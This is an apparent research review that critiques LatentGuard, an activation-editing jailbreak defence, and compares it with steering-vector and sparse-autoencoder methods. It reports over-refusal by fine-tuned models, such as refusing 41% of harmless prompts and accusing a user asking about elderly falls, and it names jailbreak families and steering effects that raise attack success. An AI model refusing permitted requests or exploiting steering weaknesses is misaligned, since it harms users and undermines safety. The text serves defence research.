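LatentGuard's third stage edits the language model's activations so that the model itself refuses or answers, whereas a detector leaves them unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, the edit raised refusals of persuasion attacks from 79.0% to 92.2% and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 41.4% to zero. But Shu and colleagues already knew which test prompts were harmful, and they used the same prompts to pick the best settings. A deployed system would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and use settings chosen in advance.

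### The edit, step by step

The edit happens while the fine-tuned model processes the prompt:

1. The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer.
2. The encoder turns each token's activation into a code.
3. The defence overwrites some labelled entries of the code and keeps the rest.
4. The decoder turns the edited code back into an activation, which replaces the original.
5. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model writes its response.

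In the third step, the defence replaces each entry it is meant to raise with +α × s and each entry it is meant to lower with −α × s, where α is the strength of the edit and s is a fixed scale. Shu and colleagues use a scale of 2 in their examples, so a strength of 2.5 sets the chosen entries to +5 or −5.

There are two modes. The refuse mode raises the entries for attack strategies and lowers the benign flag. The answer mode does the reverse. Suppose a code has just three entries, for attack, benignness and topic, and one coordinate of the decoded activation is

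0.5 × attack − 0.5 × benign + topic

| Edit | Attack | Benign | Topic | Decoded coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 | −1.55 |
| Refuse mode | 5 | −5 | −1.3 | 3.7 |
| Answer mode | −5 | 5 | −1.3 | −6.3 |

If the later layers tend to produce a refusal when this coordinate is positive, the model answers the unedited prompt and refuses after the first edit. The real decoder is a neural network with 4,096 output coordinates, and refusal probably depends on many of them.

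The edit replaces the old values instead of adding to them, so it discards the encoder's confidence. An attack entry of 0.1 and one of 3 both become 5. That value is extreme, since it corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the label and lies five standard deviations from the centre of the prior. Shu and colleagues tried setting entries as far out as ±40.

The refuse mode raises the entries for "detected attack strategies", but Shu and colleagues do not say what detects these strategies, whether the mode also raises the entries for the 30 harm categories, or whether the edit continues while the model writes its response. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) addresses the last question for a simpler edit that adds a refusal direction to the activations. Its system decides once per prompt whether to steer the whole response. Deciding again at every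 token would have pushed responses further and further towards refusal, because the detector also classifies the tokens of a response to a flagged prompt as harmful.

### Results on Qwen and Mistral

The table shows the share of prompts each model refused. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The harmful ones come from AdvBench, first in plain form and then with three kinds of disguise.

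| Model | Prompts | Base model | After fine-tuning | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 0.0% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| | Plain harmful | 3.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 2.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| | Persuasion (PAP) | 0.7% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| | DRA | 0.0% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless | 0.7% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| | Plain harmful | 3.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 0.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
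| | Persuasion (PAP) | 0.7% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| | DRA | 0.0% | 85.9% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in refusing attacks. For persuasion attacks on Qwen, it supplied 78.3 of the 91.5 percentage points. The edit added the other 13.2, cutting the share of attacks that still got an answer by more than half, from 21.0% to 7.8%.

Fine-tuning had made the model refuse harmless prompts, and the edit corrected this. Gentler fine-tuning or the correct chat template might have prevented much of the problem.

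The base models' oddly low refusal rates on plain harmful requests may inflate the gain from fine-tuning. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran 15 instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3-8B, with their own chat templates. They report that aligned models answer almost none of the plain requests in AdvBench and a similar collection. If Shu and colleagues used the wrong template, or a version of Qwen without safety training, fine-tuning the ordinary chat model would produce a smaller gain.

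Shu and colleagues do not test the edit on a model without the special fine-tuning. The edit may work by switching between the accepting and refusing formats that the fine-tuning taught. If so, it might have much less effect on a model that never learned those formats.

Refusal rates also differ from the safety scores, which another language model, Claude, gave the responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Base Qwen refused none of the DRA attacks but scored 0.92 for safety, so most of its answers were apparently not very harmful. On Mistral, the full defence refused 99.2% of DRA attacks but scored 0.90, slightly below the base model, which refused none and scored 0.92.

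If the judge had given every refusal a perfect score, the average would have been at least 0.99, so many of the responses that counted as refusals must have lost marks. They may have included harmful details in their reasoning before declining, or the refusal classifier and the judge may have used different criteria for a refusal. Experts checked the classifier on a 20% sample, but Shu and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

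### What the edit does at strength zero

Shu and colleagues tried the edit on Qwen at 72 settings, combining eight layers with nine strengths from 0 to 20. The table shows the share of prompts refused at some of these settings.

| Setting | Harmless | Adaptive | Persuasion | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41% | 94% | 79% | 91% |
| Layer 13, strength 0 | 4% | 91% | 83% | 95% |
| Layer 13, strength 5 | 0% | 94% | 83% | 95% |
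| Layer 17, strength 2.5 | 5% | 98% | 61% | 99% |
| Layer 23, strength 2.5 | 14% | 88% | 92% | 88% |

An edit of strength zero still changes the activations, because the published rule sets the chosen entries to 0 and the decoder's output still replaces the original activation. At layer 13, this alone cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 41% to 4%. Raising the strength to 5 lowered it only from 4% to 0%.

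Most of the repair at this layer therefore came from something other than raising the benign flag. The decoder may fail to reconstruct whatever made the fine-tuned model refuse so often. Overwriting the entries could also have contributed, because it discards the encoder's original values. Decoding an unedited code would distinguish these explanations, but Shu and colleagues do not report that test or comment on the results at strength zero.

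If the two modes overwrite the same entries, they are also the same at strength zero, since +0 and −0 are equal. The second row of the table would then describe a single operation that a defender could apply to every prompt without knowing which ones are harmful. That would be more practical than choosing between two modes, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from one row of a sweep on one model.

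Stronger edits often made the model refuse fewer attacks, although the refuse mode is meant to increase refusals. At layer 17, refusals of persuasion attacks fell from 64% at strength 0 to 27% at strength 20. For the Adaptive attacks, 62 of the 72 settings gave fewer refusals than fine-tuning alone. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, and at strength 20 they were 2% or less at every layer.

The model thus refused less often at high strength in both modes. A simple explanation is that any large disturbance makes this model less likely to refuse, whatever the edited entries represent. Swapping the modes, or overwriting randomly chosen entries with equally extreme values, would test this, but Shu and colleagues report neither control. The fall in refusals of harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence that the benign flag controls benignness.

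### Settings chosen on the test prompts

The results in the main table come from different settings. For Qwen, the figures for Adaptive and DRA attacks come from layer 17, and the figure for persuasion attacks comes from layer 23. At layer 17 with the same strength, the model refused 61% of persuasion attacks, compared with 79% without the edit. At layer 23, it refused fewer Adaptive and DRA attacks than it did without the edit.

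A defender who does not know which attack is coming has to use one setting for all of them. With the best single settings in the sweep, the model refused about 91% of attacks on average, compared with 88% for fine-tuning alone and 96% when each attack gets its own best setting. Using a single setting therefore reduces the edit's average gain from about eight percentage points to about two and a half. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the best single settings were also chosen using the test results.

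The best of many settings may also have scored highest partly by luck. Most of the refusal rates match whole numbers of prompts out of 128, so each test set probably had about that many. If so, the gain on Adaptive attacks came from about four prompts and the gain on persuasion attacks from about 17. If all 72 settings had a true refusal rate of 94% and each ran on its own sample of 128 prompts, the best would typically reach about 98%, more than the 97.7% that Shu and colleagues report for Adaptive attacks. The settings actually all used the same prompts, which leaves less room for luck, but selection could still explain most of such a small gain.

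The evidence for a gain on persuasion attacks is stronger. With 128 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 71% to 85% before the edit and 86% to 96% after it. These intervals do not account for the choice of settings. Shu and colleagues averaged three runs and report only that the standard deviations of the refusal rates were below 10%. If the standard deviation were close to 10 percentage points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points, and a gain of 13 points would be inconclusive.

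A defender could avoid most of these problems by choosing the layer and strength on one set of prompts and reporting results on a separate set that includes a new attack method.

### Familiar attacks

Shu and colleagues tested the defence on three attack methods that they had also used to build the training data. Only the underlying requests were new, since they came from AdvBench instead of SorryBench. The results therefore show that the defence can handle new requests under familiar attack methods, but not whether it can handle unseen methods, which the paper lists as future work.

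The name "Adaptive" can also be misleading. It refers to an attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024, more than a year before LatentGuard. The attack adapts to the weaknesses of particular language models, but nobody redesigned it to get past the VAE or the edit, so against LatentGuard it represents an oblivious attacker.

Shu and colleagues name HarmBench as a second source of harmful test prompts but report no separate results for it. Those results would have provided a second test on requests from outside the training data.

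No later experiments, replications or independent tests of LatentGuard appear to have been published by December 2026, and the unreleased code and models make replication difficult. NeurIPS's *Contributed Talk Session 1* (2025) lists the work as a talk at a workshop on machine learning and regulation, and it did not appear as a main conference paper. In the workshop abstract, Shu and colleagues call the gains on Qwen "statistically significant", although the September 2025 preprint contains no significance test.

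### Choosing the mode

In the experiments, harmful prompts went through the refuse mode and harmless prompts through the answer mode. The results cover only half of the possible combinations. For persuasion attacks and harmless prompts on Qwen, the refusal rates are:

| Prompt | Refuse mode | Answer mode |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attack | 92.2% | Not reported |
| Harmless | Not reported | 0.0% |

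A deployed system needs a gate, a component that chooses the mode for each prompt. Shu and colleagues describe no tested rule for this choice. When the gate chooses wrongly, the edit pushes the model towards the wrong response, and no results are reported for these combinations of prompt and mode.

Let R be the gate's recall, the share of attacks that it sends to the refuse mode, and let w be the share of attacks that the model still refuses in the answer mode. The overall refusal rate for persuasion attacks on Qwen is then

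R × 92.2% + (1 − R) × w

In the worst case, the model never refuses in the answer mode, so w is zero. The gate then needs a recall of 79.0 / 92.2, or about 86%, for the full system to refuse as many persuasion attacks as the fine-tuned model does without any edit. For Adaptive attacks, it needs 94.4 / 97.7, or about 97%. If the model still refused half of the persuasion attacks in the answer mode, a recall of about 69% would be enough for those attacks.

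A more cautious design would edit only the prompts that the gate flags. An attack that the gate missed would then reach the fine-tuned model unedited. This is hard to do here because both fine-tuned models refuse far too many harmless prompts for a public service unless the answer mode corrects them. This over-refusal from the first stage forces the defender to push most traffic towards answering, including any attacks that the gate missed.

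The VAE itself is the obvious gate, since the defence can read the benign flag before overwriting it. But the edit then uses only information that the VAE has already extracted, so it exaggerates the VAE's judgement whether that judgement is right or wrong. The commercial firewall that supplied the training labels could also be the gate, but a firewall accurate enough to control the edit could block harmful prompts directly, without a VAE.

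Mishra and colleagues tested how well 38 classifiers on activations recognise disguised requests. They used 15 models and 2,248 reworded prompts, of which 750 were harmful SorryBench requests with a persuasive framing. For each model, they set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The models refused 4.7% of the persuasively framed requests. Among the classifiers that read the last token of the instruction, the best caught 26%.

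With that recall, and no refusals in the answer mode, the edited Qwen would refuse only about 24% of persuasion attacks. A gate built on LatentGuard's VAE should do better on the persuasion methods in its own training data. Mishra and colleagues tested their classifiers, none of which was a VAE, on rewordings that were not in the training data, so their figure is more relevant to unfamiliar kinds of persuasion. A text-based guard may not solve the problem either. Of the 750 persuasive requests to Qwen3-8B, 568 got an answer and passed both Llama Guard 3 and Zhao and colleagues' detector, at either token position.

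More training data can help. With 2,000 examples of each class, a linear probe on the last instruction token ranked persuasively framed requests as accurately as their plain versions. Classifiers trained only on sentence embeddings of the same examples still lost accuracy on the persuasive versions. This is some of the best evidence for reading the model's activations. But when the researchers set the probe's threshold using harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers.

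### A gate that copies the model's own decision

Reading the last token of the whole prompt gives better detection. With only 200 training prompts per model, Zhao and colleagues' method caught 44% of all the harmful reworded prompts at this position, while the models themselves refused 32%. But as Zhao and colleagues' results suggested, this position mostly reveals whether the model is about to refuse, which is a drawback when choosing a mode.

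Mishra and colleagues confirmed this by comparing pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated the AUROC of its classifier score for predicting its own refusals, then added the two values and subtracted 1. If both models shared a single score based only on the text, the result would be 0. For example, if that score ranked model A's refused prompts above its answered ones 60% of the time, it would do the same for model B only 40% of the time, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, and 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. A positive value means that each model's score follows that model's own decisions.

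Zhao and colleagues' detector had a value of 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token of the prompt. On the reworded prompts, every classifier that beat the model's own refusals had a value of at least 0.25. The better detectors were therefore largely measuring the model's decision on a more graded scale.

A gate that copied the fine-tuned model's decision exactly would defeat the purpose of the edit. LatentGuard helps only where that model is about to make a mistake, either by answering an attack or by refusing a harmless prompt. The gate would send those attacks to the answer mode and those harmless prompts to the refuse mode. Refusal rates on Qwen would then stay at their unedited levels of roughly 79% for persuasion attacks and 41% for harmless prompts.

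An example from Mishra and colleagues shows how this could happen. Qwen3-8B declined a request for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". The detector at the last token of the prompt flagged the request, but the one at the last token of the instruction did not. In LatentGuard, the first detector would have sent a harmless joke to the refuse mode.

### What a gate adds to steering

Other work on steering confirms that the gate is important. *AlphaSteer* (2025) notes that adding a refusal direction on every prompt can make a model refuse indiscriminately. Conditional steering avoids this by acting only when the activations pass a threshold. Conditional steering has no answer mode, so the model responds as usual to a prompt below the threshold.

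Bosco and Srinivasan compared applying their edit to every prompt with applying it only to prompts chosen by a linear probe. They tested both on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that carries information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. Both methods cut the success rate of one attack, which inserts an opening for the model's answer, from 98% to 5%. Editing on every prompt made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts that contained alarming wording. With the probe, it refused 12%, the same as the undefended model.

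That result came from the same kind of harmless prompts that the probe was trained on. On the harder OR-Bench-hard collection, the probe raised false alarms on 21% of harmless prompts, and the gated system refused 46.3% of them. A gate that works well on familiar prompts can therefore work poorly on others. Testing LatentGuard on Alpaca's everyday instructions would thus be weak evidence of how it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

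Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced the edit with a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fired. This defended as well as the edit and refused a similar share of harmless prompts on OR-Bench-hard, 47.5%. They conclude that the gated edit adds no defensive strength of its own.

The same comparison applies to LatentGuard's refuse mode. If a gate can recognise an attack, returning a stock message refuses it every time, whereas the edited Qwen still answered 7.8% of persuasion attacks. The edited model does explain its refusals, which some users may find helpful. A stock message cannot replace the answer mode, which has to answer the user's question, but a defender needs that mode only if the underlying model refuses too many harmless prompts.

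### The question about falls

Shu and colleagues illustrate the refuse mode with the question about why elderly people fall down stairs. Before the edit, the model treated the question as a genuine request for safety information. It wrote that refusing would "hinder access to critical safety knowledge" and listed hazards such as loose rugs, wet floors and poor lighting. After the edit, it refused, describing the framing as "a thinly veiled attempt" to obtain methods for harming vulnerable people.

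The prompt and the model's weights were the same both times, and only the edited code differed. The explanation after the edit therefore reflects the mode the researchers chose and is not independent evidence about the user's intentions. A carer who asked this question would have received a confident accusation with several paragraphs of reasons. The edit can produce a plausible argument for either verdict, which weakens the case for using written explanations to make refusals transparent.

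The prompt is probably labelled "adversarial" because of how it was made. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) presents persuasion attacks, in which a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a persuasion technique. The falls question reads like such a rewrite, though Shu and colleagues do not give an original request. If there was one, it may have asked how to make an elderly person fall.

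Automatic rewriting can lose a request's harmful intent. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports this problem in a different attack, which asks a language model for the opposite of a harmful request. When the request contained words such as "kill", the model often wrote a generic question about preventing harm. The falls question may have changed in a similar way. As worded, it mostly asks for information that a public health leaflet would contain, although the request for "detailed methods" is odd.

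The scoring method then matters a great deal. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* rates each response from 1 to 5 against the original harmful request and counts only a 5 as a successful jailbreak. A list of loose rugs and wet floors would probably score much lower, so the attack would have failed even without the edit. LatentGuard's refusal rate counts the same answer against the fine-tuned model and counts the refusal after the edit as an improvement.

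Some of the 17 or so additional refusals of persuasion attacks may be of this kind. Shu and colleagues have published only this one response to an attack, so outsiders cannot tell how many. Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap when they audited 135 replies that a phrase-matching rule had counted as answers to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unexpected words.

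A prompt framed as prevention can still be a successful attack. In another of Mishra and colleagues' examples, Gemma-3-12B received a prompt about fraudulent activities for the sake of "effective fraud prevention" and began to explain common techniques for fabricating invoices. None of the detectors they compared on this example flagged the prompt. A defence that judged prompts by their framing would treat this one like the earlier prompt, which led only to advice about loose rugs.

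## Side effects of the edit and simpler alternatives

Even when a defence chooses the right mode for a prompt, the edit can make the answer worse. The VAE loses some information whenever it rebuilds an activation, and changing the latent code may create an activation that no prompt would produce. Simpler methods avoid some of this damage, and researchers have tested several of them more thoroughly than the VAE.

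### Damage from reconstruction

To measure reconstruction damage, researchers replace a model's activations with unedited reconstructions and check how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The prediction loss rose by 0.198 per token, and by 0.222 on the chat version of the model. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.198 means the model gave the actual next token about 18% less probability on average, since e^(−0.198) is 0.82.

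There is no such figure for LatentGuard. Its VAE has a much smaller latent code than a typical sparse autoencoder, and it may do worse on subjects such as programming if these were rare among its training prompts.

A simple correction removes this kind of damage:

x′ = x + decoder(edited code) − decoder(original code)

If the edit changes nothing, the last two terms cancel and the activation does not change. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) adds the reconstruction error back in this way, but LatentGuard's published rule does not. Testing LatentGuard with this correction would also help explain why its edit removed most refusals of harmless prompts even at strength zero. If those refusals returned, reconstruction error had removed them.

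The correction might weaken the edit because it keeps everything the VAE failed to capture, which may include signs of harm or of the attack.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Overwriting some entries of a code and keeping the rest can create a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

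They also compared natural and altered activations in real models. Three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and edits along a difference of averages, produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

LatentGuard's edits are large enough for this to be a concern. If the edit sets all 21 attack entries and the benign flag to +5 or −5, these 22 entries contribute 550 to the code's squared length, compared with about 22 in a code drawn from the prior. The squared length of a code from the prior has a standard deviation of 64, so the increase is about eight standard deviations.

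Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding a steering vector gives, with probability 1, an activation that no prompt could have produced. A model accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous activation space.

The proof has several conditions:

- The model's weights start from ordinary random values and go through a finite number of training steps.
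- The feed-forward layers use smooth functions such as GELU. (More precisely, each function must equal its Taylor series near every point.)
- The steering vector is random or a difference between two averages, and the defender adds it at every token.
- Activations are exact real numbers, so the proof does not cover quantised models, which round them.

Even a vector chosen to match at one token would almost surely fail to match at the next. The theorem does not cover a VAE's edit, which changes each activation by a different amount, but the argument about gaps suggests a similar result.

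However, the theorem rules out only exact matches. Moving an activation by a millionth of a unit would also put it in a gap, so the result does not measure how unnatural an edit is. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

Their experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters. For each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find one that reproduced the activation. This recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

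They also looked for text that has the same effect as steering. Showing a model 32 to 64 examples of answered harmful requests could stop it refusing, but moved its activations further from the steered ones. So text and steering can produce similar behaviour through different internal states. A defender therefore has to test the edited model directly, because the unedited model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how it behaves after an edit.

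### When an unnatural activation does harm

An activation outside the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. If a layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(x + v) = Wx

and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues extend this to all the remaining layers together. For example, if later layers used only the sign of a coordinate, raising it from 0.5 to 40 would have no effect on the answer.

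The change does matter if it activates part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, c − 10), and c never exceeds 6 on real text. The unit then outputs 0 on all real text, so training doesn't correct its effect on later layers. An edit that sets c to 40 makes the unit output 30.

Such a unit might produce the intended refusal through an unusual mechanism, which a defender could accept. It might also cause a fault that appears only in other contexts, such as long conversations or another language. Grant and colleagues reduced the risk with a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought them closer without reducing the intervention's accuracy.

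### Pulling edited activations back

Luo and colleagues correct activations after the edit, using a diffusion model that they trained on a billion activations from web text. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. To correct an edited activation, they first rescale it and mix it with noise:

noisy activation = 0.5 × edited activation + 0.5 × noise

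The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides fine details, including unnatural ones, and the model replaces them with ones typical of real activations. A strong edit should still be detectable despite the noise, so its intended effect can survive. On unedited activations, this process raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, about a quarter of the increase from the sparse autoencoder.

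A language model rated outputs steered along 500 directions from the sparse autoencoder for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. With the correction, outputs expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The correction also helped in steering a chat model towards three personality traits. For the trait "evil", the corrected model at a steering strength of 3 was as fluent as the uncorrected model at 2, but both scored only 34 out of 100, and the published examples are hard to follow.

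None of these tests measured whether the model refused jailbreaks. The correction treats each token separately and may remove useful information along with the unnatural details. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times per token, so the correction needs roughly eight times as much computation as the language model.

A simpler precaution is to keep the edited entries within the range that the encoder produces for real prompts. For example, a defender could set the DRA entry to its average value on DRA prompts instead of +5. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) similarly limits how far an edit may move the pattern of active entries away from that of reference text, but strong steering still made the output less fluent.

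### One steering vector, with or without a condition

The simplest alternative to the VAE is to add one fixed vector, such as a multiple of the refusal direction, to the activations. This method doesn't reconstruct the activations, so a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the refusal vector only when a prompt meets a condition. They compute a second vector from the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and measure how closely a new prompt's activation aligns with it. If the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold, the system adds the refusal vector throughout the model's response. The model's weights stay the same, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

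The table shows the share of prompts refused by three of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Prompts | No steering | Vector on every prompt | Vector with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | Harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| | Harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
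| | Harmless | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

The condition prevented nearly all the over-refusal, but the test was easy. The harmful test prompts came from SorryBench, and a language model had written the harmful training prompts as variations on SorryBench requests. The harmless prompts were everyday Alpaca instructions in both training and testing. These results do not show how well the condition would work on disguised requests or on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

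Other methods vary the edit more gradually. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AdaSteer, which adjusts the edit's strength using directions for both harmfulness and refusal. *AlphaSteer* learns an edit that depends on the activation and constrains that edit to stay close to zero for benign prompts. Like a VAE's edit, it can differ from prompt to prompt, but it does not require rebuilding the activation.

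### Sparse autoencoders

O'Brien and colleagues looked for entries in a sparse autoencoder's code that control refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. They recorded which entries were active while the model refused a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, then raised each candidate to see its effect. Fixing the best one at a high value reliably increased refusals. The table compares two such values with a system-prompt instruction to consider safety. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless prompts, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

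| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful refused, WildGuard | Harmless refused, WildGuard | Harmless refused, XSTest | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Entry set to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Entry set to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so an accuracy of 36% is not far above guessing. The model gave wrong answers but did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. Because O'Brien and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, the damage must have come from the edit itself.

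In a control experiment, raising an entry that made the model talk about philosophy lowered benchmark scores at least as much as raising the refusal entry did. The loss of ability therefore probably comes from this kind of edit in general, rather than from refusing more often. An edit to Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, got much better results by choosing the entries differently. They compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a jailbreak template, looking only at the request's tokens. They used a statistical test to find the entries that the template consistently changed. Their defence shifts these entries back by their average change, which makes the request look more like its plain version.

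Tests of the method covered four models and thirteen attacks, with five attack templates used for training. On all four models, the method gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than a single steering vector computed directly from activations. This included attacks absent from training, such as persuasive rewordings and PAIR. On three of the models, MMLU accuracy hardly fell even when safety improved a lot. The main side effect was that the models followed instructions less well, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety.

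Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they edited too few entries, and that effective defences often need to edit tens to hundreds. The two studies also used different models, layers and ways of changing the entries, so the number of entries may not fully explain the failures. Assogba and colleagues' measure of general ability combines MMLU, instruction following and fluency, but leaves out refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where O'Brien and colleagues' method did badly.

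The finished defence does not need the autoencoder at all. The decoder multiplies the code z by a matrix W and adds a constant, which cancels when the reconstruction error is added back. For a fixed shift δ in the code,

x′ = decoder(z + δ) + x − decoder(z) = x + Wδ

The defender can compute Wδ once and use it as an ordinary steering vector, so the sparse autoencoder's benefit is in helping to find a better vector. A VAE with a non-linear decoder cannot be simplified in this way, because the same change to the code can affect different activations in different ways. That flexibility could be an advantage, but Shu and colleagues' main results include no comparison with a steering vector.

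### Unintended changes in safety

Steering a model for one purpose can weaken its refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that targeted traits such as openness and sycophancy, not refusal, on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%. With a simple jailbreak added, the success rate under the same steering was 80%.

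The effect depended on how closely each vector aligned with the refusal direction. On five of the six models, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on one type of jailbreak. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction helped attackers, and one that pointed along it made the model refuse more harmless prompts.

Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

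*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering vectors substantially increased jailbreak success, even when they were learned from benign data to make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON. LatentGuard's answer mode carries a similar risk for any attack that the gate misses.

Labelling the entries does not rule out such side effects. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a vector for unsafe responses into parts and found that some of them concerned refusal. A VAE's benign flag could also combine several properties.

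### Control experiments

A defender can use five controls to find out what a VAE's edit does and whether a simpler method would work as well:

- Encode and decode activations with no edit, and compare the model's prediction loss, refusals and answers with those of the original model. Repeating this with the edit, both with and without the reconstruction error added back, shows how much of the effect comes from reconstruction.
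- Edit randomly chosen unlabelled entries, adjusting the values so that the decoded activation moves as far as it does in the real edit. If refusals change by a similar amount, the labels explain little of the effect.
- Test knowledge, mathematics and instruction following in both modes, and count wrong answers separately from refusals.
- Test harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as those in XSTest, and let the gate choose the mode for each one.
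- Average the change that the edit makes to activations over a set of harmful training prompts, and add this average as a single steering vector at the same layer. Both methods should use the same gate, and the defender should tune their strengths on the same prompts. If the vector works equally well on new attacks, the defender does not need to run the VAE to produce refusals.

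## What autoencoder defences for image classifiers showed

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups used autoencoders to protect image classifiers. The first results looked excellent, but other researchers soon defeated the best-known ones. That experience helped set the standards researchers now use to test defences of every kind.

Autoencoder defences for image classifiers were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them while a person still sees the same thing. The size of a change can be measured in several ways. Suppose one attacker changes a single pixel by 0.4 and another changes 16 pixels by 0.1 each. Both images are a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from the original, but the total change is 0.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second, and the largest change to any pixel is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second.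 A defence that resists attacks limited by one of these measures may fail against attacks limited by another.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trained plain autoencoders on ordinary images only. The defence rejects an image if its reconstruction error is too high. It passes every other image through an autoencoder and gives the rebuilt version to the classifier. The idea was that ordinary images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images. A heavily altered image would be far from this surface, so its reconstruction error would be high enough for the defence to reject it. A slightly altered image would be close to the surface, and rebuilding would move it back towards it.

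Meng and Chen counted either a rejection or a correct label as a success. On the MNIST handwritten digits, MagNet succeeded on at least 99% of images under nine of ten attacks, and on 92% under the other. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, it succeeded on 76% to 100%. MagNet lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Six of the ten attacks on MNIST were mild enough that the unprotected classifier still labelled at least 72% of the images correctly. More importantly, all the attacks targeted only the classifier, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. When Meng and Chen attacked the rebuilding autoencoder and the classifier together, with the detectors switched off, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero.

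They responded by training eight autoencoders and choosing one at random for each test. Accuracy rose to about 81%, which is roughly what the odds predict. An image built against one autoencoder nearly always defeated that one, but the system labelled about 92.5% of such images correctly when it used any of the other seven:

7/8 × 92.5% = 81%

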